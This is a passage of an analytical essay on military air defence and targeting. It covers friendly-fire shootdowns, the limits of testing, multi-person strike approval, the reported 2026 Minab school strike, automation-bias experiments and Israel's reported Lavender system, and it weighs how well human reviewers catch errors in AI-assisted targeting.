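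Neither the United States nor Kuwait seems to have published the result of the investigation by early December. In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that their own low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported the interview and noted that nobody had corroborated the story of the single fighter. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that a Congressional Research Service tally lists the three losses as friendly fire.

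If the reports are right, a trained pilot made the same kind of mistake three times within minutes, with no automated battery involved. Something similar may have happened on 4 December, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, the American command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran had launched drones and missiles in the area. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

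### Aircraft and missiles in the same sky

| Aircraft lost | What the defenders took it for | Where the mistake began | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A fighter about to attack | People misread accurate data | The captain gave the order |
| Tornado, 2003 | A radar-homing missile | Software classified it wrongly | The crew went along with the software |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Interference created a false track | A launcher in automatic mode, after an order to get ready |
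| F/A-18, 2024 | A cruise missile | Faulty equipment and a mistaken belief that all jets had landed | The captain gave the order |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot |

Only one of these aircraft was lost because a machine fired when nobody had meant it to. In the other cases, a person chose to fire or went along with the software. The accidents therefore do not show whether people or machines are safer at this job. In every case, a friendly or civilian aircraft flew where the defenders expected an attack, and they had minutes or less to identify it.

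This pattern could partly reflect which mistakes become public. A downed aircraft leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, but if a gun wastes a burst on a bird, the crew may simply reload. The absence of known C-RAM accidents with aircraft is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The pattern is still credible because no helicopter or jet flies along the curved path of a mortar bomb. A radar that has tracked an object along that path for a second or two has therefore identified it fairly well, without a radio code or any guess about intentions. A cruise missile and an F/A-18 approaching a carrier both fly level under power, so defenders need IFF, data links and knowledge of who is supposed to be flying to tell them apart. These failed in 2003 and 2024. An aircraft may still be in danger from artillery interception if it crosses the line of fire, but a machine can check for that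 with the same radar.

### What tests can establish

Supporters of the present division say that engineers can test interception because the task is bounded. They are right about misses. If a C-RAM gun really stops three shells in four, about 70 live shots on a range are enough to measure that rate to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. According to Rider, the Army had held six major demonstrations and ten smaller tests by 2008, using data from attacks in Iraq. A fire plan for a river crossing can't be tested this way, because nobody could repeat the crossing 70 times against a real enemy.

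Rare mistakes are much harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misidentifies fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 flights without an error. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the error rate. Showing that a system does better than Patriot's wartime rate of one aircraft in 20,500 flights would take over 60,000. Engineers can run that many trials by playing recordings of air traffic to the software instead of flying the aircraft. But recordings from peacetime will not contain the interference between radars that produced the false missile in 2003.

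Testers can rely less on counting test results when the targets are shells. They can show from the physics that aircraft do not fly the paths that shells do, then check that the software applies this rule correctly. Testing therefore supports delegation best when the target behaves in a way that almost nothing else does. The same methods would make a much weaker case for delegating to Patriot in airspace crowded with aircraft.

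An army also has to act on what it learns, and in two cases people had found a weakness years before it killed anyone. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and that it remained puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Hawley and his colleagues had concluded in the early years of Patriot that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

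### Drones and networks

Small drones are harder to identify by their flight path than shells are, because they can turn, hover and fly slowly. A drone may also be the defender's own. Cameras help with identification. Bode and Watts quote the maker of Crotale, a French short-range air defence system, as saying that its infrared camera can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. But several close-in systems, when working automatically, can fire about six seconds after detecting a target, which leaves an operator little time to look.

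Shooting down one's own drone by mistake usually destroys equipment without killing anyone, so commanders can reasonably accept more errors over a base that only drones fly near than over one where helicopters bring in the wounded at the same height. Commanders could close the low airspace to crewed aircraft during an attack or, as the Defense Science Board suggested, give returning aircraft fixed corridors. Both measures make the task somewhat simpler, as it is with shells, but they also restrict the army's own flying, and an enemy who discovers a corridor can send drones down it.

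Swarms create a different problem, because even a gun that identifies everything correctly runs out of ammunition. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and fires 200 to 300 per burst, so the crew has to reload after five to seven bursts. A success rate from tests against single incoming rounds is therefore a poor predictor of how the gun would perform against 50 drones.

Wider networks could prevent some accidents like those of the past. The Patriot crew would have been less likely to fire at the Tornado if they had known where it was, and the Defense Science Board wanted air defence systems to share far more data. But networks can also mislead crews, as the cases at sea show. The track number on the *Vincennes* changed because two ships were sharing their tracks, and the sailors on the *Gettysburg* assumed that their link was working when it was not. If one radar labels a jet a missile and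 the network copies the label to five ships, the crews may also mistake the matching labels for confirmation, though none of them has checked.

A C-RAM gun at a base avoids most of this because its own radar tracks the shell all the way to the base. That changes if the gun fires at drones based on a distant sensor's report, a use that the American exemption for local defence has covered since 2023. The gun could then keep its legal category and its good record against shells while doing a job much closer to the one at which Patriot failed.

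## What approval by several people adds

Armies have several people with separate duties examine a planned strike before the guns fire, and those who want to keep people in charge of fire plans count on this as a safeguard. It works well against one person's slip but badly against an error in information that everyone uses. The people approving the strike can then mistake their agreement for confirmation, as ship crews can when they see copies of one radar's label. The deadliest known American targeting mistake of 2026 was reportedly of this kind.

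### Who checks a planned strike

American joint doctrine, which covers operations by several services together, examines a proposed target in two steps. In *vetting*, intelligence analysts assess whether the information about the target is accurate. In *validation*, the staff asks whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) permit it. The Army's targeting cycle includes the same questions. For the brigade at the river, the work would fall roughly as follows:

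| Who | What they check | What they mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Observer or intelligence analyst | Whether the target is what the staff thinks it is, and still there | Their own view of it, drone pictures, radar fixes, databases |
| Fires cell | Whether the strike follows the commander's guidance, suits the weapon and endangers friendly troops | The target list, the map of friendly units, ammunition reports |
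| Airspace control | Whether shells or rockets will cross an aircraft's path | Flight routes and altitudes |
| Legal adviser | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm is not excessive | The staff's file on the target, no-strike lists, damage estimates |
| Commander | Whether the result is worth the risk | Summaries of all the above |

These people have unequal authority over the strike. The commander, or an officer to whom she has delegated the decision, approves it. The lawyer advises her but has no formal veto. Airspace controllers can delay firing in practice, because the fires cell has to respect restrictions that others have set, as the Lieber Institute explains.

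Some of the checking probably exists because officers distrust their software. AFATDS, the Army's main artillery program, can already test whether a fire mission breaks a restriction on the map. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Army War College design study, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff note that leaders usually confirm the result with airspace managers and others anyway. They think leaders probably doubt that the program has the latest positions.

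The airspace controller knows things that nobody else in the chain knows, but the lawyer and the commander mostly read what the analyst has compiled. If the file on the farmhouse leaves out the clinic 250 metres away, the lawyer will apply the law correctly but without taking the clinic into account.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have the strictest form of multi-person approval. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the codes in a launch order against codes from a locked safe and then turn their switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. Normally a second launch centre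 must also send the command.

Requiring two officers to carry out a nuclear launch protects against a rogue officer and procedural mistakes. The officers do not judge whether the target is the right one, and the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In a fire plan, people rarely doubt that an order is genuine. They need to know whether the building at those coordinates is what the file describes, and having a second person confirm the order does not help them find out.

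Nuclear forces guard against false information by requiring separate sources. The United States looks to both infrared satellites and ground radars to confirm a missile attack. In November 1979 a training scenario on a computer at the American warning centre produced a picture of a massive Soviet attack, which would have looked the same to a larger crew. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

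An interception crew has no time for several people to approve each shot in turn. If three people take four seconds each, a mortar bomb that lands in ten seconds will hit before the third has finished. A hasty extra step can also add confusion, as the order to ready the Patriot launchers did in 2003. Several people can still approve the gun's site, defended area and automatic mode in advance.

### Independent and shared errors

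Suppose three people review each strike, and each of them fails to catch a bad strike one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, so one bad strike in a thousand gets through. This is the usual argument for adding reviewers, and it depends entirely on their mistakes being independent.

Now suppose that a fifth of the bad strikes result from an error in data that all three use, such as a wrong label in a database, and that nobody can detect it from the file. The reviewers catch the other errors as before. If *s* is the share of bad strikes with a shared error, *m* the chance that one reviewer misses any other error, and *n* the number of reviewers, then:

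*share of bad strikes that get through = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ*

| Reviewers | No shared errors | A fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% |
| 2 | 1% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 20.08% |
| 10 | Practically none | 20% |

With three reviewers, about 20 per cent of bad strikes get through, which is 200 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Adding seven more reviewers would barely lower that rate. Adding one person who has a new drone picture and catches only half of all errors, including the shared ones, would cut it to 10 per cent.

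The numbers are invented, since no army has published how often its reviewers miss a bad strike or how often they miss the same one. Real cases are less clear-cut, because an experienced officer may distrust an old file without being able to say what is wrong with it. But adding reviewers cannot reduce the rate of missed bad strikes below the rate at which they all make the same error.

### The strike on the school at Minab

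On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Just Security describes evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), 25 Democrats cited reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. They wrote that, if these reports are true, it would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

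The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. In the American target data, the building was apparently still part of the base. According to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

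According to press reports summarised in the senators' letter, one analyst noted in 2019 that the naval site seemed to have become a school. The note went into a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database staffs use to develop targets. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Another U.S. Senate letter describes the school as repeatedly "revalidated as a legitimate military target".

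The Pentagon's target-development platform also had automatic alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these alerts. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school. All three are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

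The role of Maven, the military's main targeting software, is still unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on it during the campaign to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, but this does not establish that Maven proposed or ranked this building. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, the sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who had built the target lists. They thought the compound would have been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

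These statements came before the July reports about the warnings, and the people who made them had reasons to defend either the software or the process. Maven could have contributed indirectly by making it possible to prepare more strikes than people could check, but nobody has published evidence for or against this. If CNN's sources are right, though, the automatic alerts were correct and people overrode them.

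The investigation has produced no public findings. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A U.S. official told CNN that a separate inquiry had replaced that stage because the investigators had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. This is a reasonable point, since the Defense Intelligence Agency usually does the third stage and had reportedly supplied the outdated data. Another CNN source said that both reviews could have gone ahead together.

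A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report. The official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. That month, President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

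In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile aimed at the base next door. This fits the account that a database entry was wrong, because the missile hit the place people had sent it. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. On 20 October Hegseth said that the American investigation was continuing and that its results would be released when the time was right, according to *Хегсет* (2026) from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them by early December.

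### What more approvers would have changed

Several people had probably reviewed the target already. Albergotti writes that military lawyers normally examine the target list, and other reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If those reviewers notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of new and old satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Without it, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the entry. A second lawyer reading the same entry would probably have reached the same conclusion.

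A reviewer with other information might have stopped the strike. The analyst from 2019 could have, as could anyone who compared recent pictures or searched the internet, since even Iranian business listings showed the school. Human Rights Watch notes that American forces had in recent years added teams that advise on civilians near a target. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, the senators accuse Hegseth of cutting the staff for this work at the combatant commands by more than 90 per cent. Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have examined this target. But their job was to look for facts that a list of military sites leaves out, so cutting them removes more protection than cutting the same number of people who only read the list.

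The reported bypassing of warnings is a different failure, because it means commanders knew some of their data were old. Another approver might have refused, but he might also have agreed, since he would have been under the same pressure to produce targets. Shared pressure can make people's errors dependent, just as a bad database can. A software lock would have been more reliable. It could keep a target off the strike list until someone outside the headquarters had added a recent picture, with no button for skipping the step. A building that has stood in one place for years seldom needs to be hit within the hour, which weakens commanders' likely objection that the lock could delay an urgent strike.

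Minab also weakens the claim that people can exercise careful judgement because a fire plan leaves time for it. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and checking a fixed building in that time was surely feasible, but the commanders reportedly did not use the time to do so. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) shows that the problem is not new by citing two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021.

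### Delay, refusals and diluted responsibility

The delay from approvals depends as much on the order of the work as on the number of people. Suppose the fires cell needs three minutes to check a strike, the airspace controllers four and the lawyer five. They take twelve minutes if they work one after another, but only five if they work at the same time. Some checks have to wait for others. For example, the lawyer cannot estimate the danger to the clinic until the fires cell has chosen a shell. A brigade with two days to plan has time for all of this. In reactive counterfire, the staff has only a minute or two for everything, so most of the approvers have to be left out or do their checks beforehand.

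Reviewers also stop good strikes. If three people must all approve a strike, and each independently rejects one good strike in twenty, the group rejects 14 per cent of good strikes. Ten people would reject 40 per cent. During a river crossing, howitzers that a cautious committee spares can keep firing at the boats. An army therefore has reason to prefer a few reviewers with different information over many who read the same file.

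People may check less carefully when they know that others will check too, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. Suppose this raises the share of bad strikes that each of three reviewers misses from 10 to 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they still miss only 2.7 per cent. They do worse than one careful person, who misses 10 per cent, only if each of them misses more than about 46 per cent. If they tend to make the same errors, a smaller loss of care is enough to cancel the benefit. Experiments are needed to find out how carefully a single approver checks.

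Having several approvers can also make it harder to assign responsibility afterwards. In the Minab case, the 2019 analyst recorded the change but not in the right database. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the old data, Central Command's officers turned them into coordinates, and senior commanders reportedly set the warnings aside. Each could plausibly blame another. An army can reduce this problem by asking each approver a specific question and recording the answer, for example "I compared a picture from this week with the file", instead of having them all sign the whole plan.

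### Varying the checks by risk

If every check takes time, an army may want to use more of them where a mistake is more likely or would be worse. American forces already do this to some extent. The staff estimates the civilian harm a strike may cause, and a high estimate can move the decision to a more senior commander. But the estimate depends on the same file, so a strike on a school that the database lists as part of a naval base may get a low estimate and miss the extra scrutiny it most needs.

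Lowrance and colleagues propose a more flexible system for a large war, in which AI might find thousands of possible targets in a short time. If 1,000 detections arrive together and an analyst needs two minutes to check each one, ten analysts will need three hours and twenty minutes, by which time many of the vehicles will have moved. If software could safely pass 700 of the detections to the next step, the analysts could check the other 300 in an hour.

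The system decides how much human checking each target gets. It uses two inputs. One is the confidence score that the image-recognition software attaches to a detection. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which she sets with something like a dial. She might set it low in a city full of civilians, and high when the enemy is about to overrun her troops in open country. The result is one of three levels:

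- **Maximum:** a person must verify the output of every step, from detection to the choice of weapon and the check for danger to others.
- **Moderate:** software carries out those steps, but a person inspects its work if the confidence score or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.
- **Minimum:** software carries out all the steps before the final authorisation.

At every level, an officer in the fires cell reviews the information and decides whether to fire, a step Lowrance and colleagues reserve for people. To avoid a queue, they want several officers to have this authority, including officers at other headquarters who could take over decisions from a busy cell.

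The calculation uses *fuzzy logic*, a method that lets a number belong partly to two categories. On scales from 0 to 100, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four of the system's nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule counts as 0 if it requires minimum human checking, 0.5 if it requires moderate checking and 1 if it requires maximum checking. If three of the four rules require moderate checking and one requires maximum, the average is 0.625, and the target gets moderate checking. An average below 0.25 would mean minimum checking, and one above 0.75 maximum. The method avoids a sudden jump in human checking when a score changes by one point.

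The proposal is sensible about where people should spend their time, but the confidence score is a weak guide to danger because it indicates how well an image matches what the software learned in training. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that such software tends to fail on images unlike its training data, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter after training on summer pictures, and its wrong answers may still get high scores. The score also doesn't reflect some of the most important errors. For example, the software could correctly identify a howitzer with 99 per cent confidence when the howitzer is in a schoolyard.

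A commander who turns up the dial accepts risk on behalf of other people, and a single setting does not distinguish between her own soldiers and nearby civilians. At the start of a war, when headquarters are short of targets, many commanders would turn it up. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the Minab warnings made a similar choice, though they had no dial.

Lowrance and colleagues did not test the system and suggest experiments as the next step. They designed it to let users add inputs, such as the likelihood of civilian harm. Another good input would be the age of the newest picture, with a rule that old data always require maximum checking, whatever the commander's tolerance. In the river crossing, the farmhouse would then get every check because of the clinic, and the howitzers behind the wood would need a new look by evening. Trenches that a drone filmed an hour ago, far from any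 house, could go straight to the officer who authorises the fire.

### Several AI reviewers

Extra reviewers could cost almost nothing if they were software. A headquarters could have ten AI systems examine every target each night, which no human staff could do. But the more often those systems make the same mistakes, the less the extra reviews would add.

Ten copies of one model, given the same file and question, are close to one reviewer. Their answers may differ slightly because of randomness in how they produce text, but they learned the same things and have the same blind spots. A decoy that deceives one copy also deceives the other nine. Models from different companies differ more, though they learn from much of the same public text. And if all the models rely on a database that labels a school as a naval building, they start from the wrong fact, however well they reason. Albergotti's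 claim that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error therefore holds only for AI that looks beyond the database.

AI reviewers with different evidence would be much more useful. One could compare this week's satellite picture with the one the target entry is based on. Another could search maps, business listings and school websites, and a third could read analysts' notes in tools not connected to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar idea, an automated check against services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine. Even three copies of the same model could catch different errors this way, because each would see different facts. They could still make the same reasoning errors, which is a reason to use different models as well and to keep a person who can look at the pictures.

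An army can measure how independent two reviewers' errors are. It could give both reviewers 100 strikes that it knows to be bad, mixed in with good ones. If each misses ten bad strikes and their errors are independent, they should both miss the same strike only about once. If they miss eight of the same strikes, adding the second reviewer has cut the failures only from ten to eight. The test works for two people, two programs or one of each, and an army could use it to choose the pair with the fewest misses in common.

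Independent warnings are useful only if people have to deal with them. If the reports about Minab are right, software had already flagged the old data and commanders bypassed the warning. A second program's objection would have saved the school only if they could not have bypassed that too.

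## What a human approver catches

An officer who approves a machine's proposals controls the outcome only if he would refuse the bad ones. Automation bias can make him accept a strike he should have stopped. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, can make him refuse a strike on an enemy battery that then keeps firing. Researchers have measured both in experiments with students, cadets and members of the public. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of experienced officers approving a fire plan.

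### Experiments on following advice

In the largest experiment, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official whose office revised the directive on autonomous weapons.) After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

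Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. How readily they followed an AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

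Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be right. The participants also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50, so they had little accuracy to lose by listening to an adviser. The study is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how many bad strikes an approver would let through.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up, came closer to that question. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. In rounds where the AI wrongly contradicted a participant who could see enough of the aircraft to check, the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent,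 after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

The cadets' training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and nobody was tired or under fire. The cadets were also no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. When the AI contradicted them, they wrongly kept their own answer 229 times and wrongly gave it up 20 times.

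The figure of 8.3 per cent also leaves out cases where a cadet and the AI make the same mistake, because they then agree and nobody notices the error. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did as well in the later rounds and the AI misidentified 100 aircraft, a cadet would disagree with it about 77 of them and keep to his answer on about 71, missing about 29 errors. A civilian would catch about 43 errors.

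Most of that difference comes from skill at identifying aircraft. The civilians would catch 63 errors if they identified aircraft as well as the cadets did, and 48 if they instead resisted bad advice as well as the cadets did. An army that wants approvers to catch errors has to keep them good at the task itself, which is difficult once software does it every day.

Simulated drone strikes produced much worse results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them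 it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Across all cases of disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is worse than chance. There, participants gave up roughly two right answers for every wrong one they corrected. The robot's appearance made little difference, as participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 68 per cent of cases and to a plain machine that displayed text in 65 per cent.

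The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the people in the drone experiment had only a fading memory of a picture. This probably explains much of the gap between the results, though the participants and tasks also differed in other ways. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, so neither 8 nor 67 per cent is an estimate for an army staff. But an approver who can look at the target himself is more like the cadets, and one who sees only a summary on a screen is more like the people in the drone experiment.

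People may also check less as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has read 500 sound proposals has little reason to study the next one closely. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had also learned to trust its software.

### Lavender and the congressional hearing

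The best-known account of hurried approval in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. The journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts The Guardian also received (The Washington Times, 2024). Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the software's choices. One officer said, "I had no additional value as a human" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

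According to reports cited in Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, the Lavender software identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10 per cent. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, because it does not distinguish fighters from other men.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same 26 days. An Israeli intelligence officer said in 2023 that having people review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation noted. That is believable for a thorough investigation, which at three hours per name would have taken the same thirty officers more than 460 working days, but much harder to believe for a ten-minute check.

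SiliconANGLE reported that the army denied using AI to target individuals, although Nover notes that the army did not deny Lavender's existence. The army also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, but officers may have broken this rule or met it with only a brief look. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers decided within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. On their account, the most important decision was how many errors to tolerate, and an officer approving a single name could not change that. Israel does not appear to have published review times or rejection rates that would settle the matter.

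The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September 2026 titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The hearing notice (2026) lists "the erosion of meaningful human control" among its concerns. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Just Security made a similar argument using Lavender as its example, and added that officers may lose the skill to judge independently.

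The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None represented the Pentagon or a software company, so the hearing gives a good account of critics' fears but little basis for judging whether they are right. Human Rights Watch had already set out its concerns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which described how AI was entering decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh the harm to civilians.

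Military officers usually answer that people still decide. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The distinction is sound, but an officer's signature does not show which of the two a system is doing. To tell, one would have to know how often officers change or reject its proposals, which the Pentagon does not seem to publish. It may not have the records. Tech Policy Press reports that the department, when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

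### Approving a plan and approving a shot

The sergeant at a C-RAM screen answers one question about one object he can see on the radar, and if he refuses, the gun does not fire. A commander who approves a fire plan has a different task, because software has already selected the options she sees and the facts on her map, and has set the order of the strikes.

Suppose that software offers the commander at the river three plans, all of which begin with the division firing its rockets at 03:00. She may choose the best of the three without learning that the software discarded a plan that would have preserved surprise by waiting until 05:15. The same can happen with single targets. In a video that KTVZ described, the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how Maven finds possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for leaders to consider. A leader can remove a target from that list, but the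 list doesn't show which targets Maven missed.

An AI's choice can sway a person's judgement. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. None of them chose the person labelled C when they judged alone, but 35 per cent did when told that an AI had picked C. Deliberate deception can be even harder to notice. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted false reports about cyber threats as often as real ones. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that an enemy who planted false reports could mislead both the planning software and the person approving its plans.

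Refusing a plan is also harder than refusing a shot. If the commander rejects the fire plan at 04:00, the boats still have to enter the water at 05:30, and her staff may have no replacement ready. That gives her a strong reason to accept a plan she only half trusts. A staff can reduce this pressure by preparing a simpler plan of its own in advance.

Time is the other difficulty. Suppose a corps commander has an hour to approve a plan, and her staff spends the first 15 minutes explaining its purpose and sequence. That leaves 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, for the targets:

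*seconds per target = (length of meeting − time for the briefing) ÷ number of targets*

| Targets in the plan | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 minutes |
| 40 | 68 seconds |
| 120 | 22.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.7 seconds |

With 120 targets, the commander has about as much time for each as the officer in the Lavender reports had. If she spends all of it checking targets one at a time, she still won't know whether the plan works as a whole. A strike on one target can warn people at another, or use guns needed for a third. The 120 targets form 7,140 pairs, and considering each pair for one second would take almost two hours. In most pairs, neither strike affects the other, but she needs a person or software to identify the pairs where one does.

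An approver with 45 minutes to approve 120 targets could spend two minutes on each of the 15 that endanger civilians or friendly troops, then use the remaining 15 minutes to review the 105 routine ones in groups. This is a much better use of her time, but only if the right targets get the closer look. If the software picks them from the same data it used for the plan, a school mislabelled in that data will be among the routine targets.

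More staff can also check targets before the meeting. An opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram says that Maven produced about 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, with a staff of roughly 20. These numbers closely resemble those from the Army's earlier trials, so they may not describe the war at all. But even 20 people, working in two shifts of ten, would have had 14 minutes for each target. So a large number of targets does not by itself force anyone to approve a strike in seconds.

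Some parts of a plan are easy to verify. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) contrasts a flight-planning program with an AI that recommends targets. A reviewer can confirm that the flight planner calculated a route correctly from the fuel, weight and weather, because the same inputs always give the same answer. The user of the targeting AI has to judge recommendations that are only probably right, and notice when conditions differ from those the system was built for. In a fire plan, a second program could check flight times, ammunition and airspace, so the commander would have the full 45 minutes to consider the choice of targets and the risks.

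### Remedies and the evidence for them

One experiment has tested ways to make people examine an AI's plan more critically, though the plans were for writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five plans with the drafts that followed from them. Three of the plans contained a plausible planted error. One group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a key step changed, and a third answered both kinds. The fourth group was given no questions.

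The group that considered assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. It did significantly better than the what-if group, though the effect was small, and its lead over the group with no questions could have been chance. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions more helpful. Staffs that use AI as a critic may therefore overrate such questions, including the one the brigade at Fort Polk asked about what would happen if the attack broke through early. These questions may still be useful, but the officers' impression that they help is weak evidence. For the river crossing, a question about assumptions might be "What makes us think the howitzers are still behind the wood?", which somebody can answer by sending a drone.

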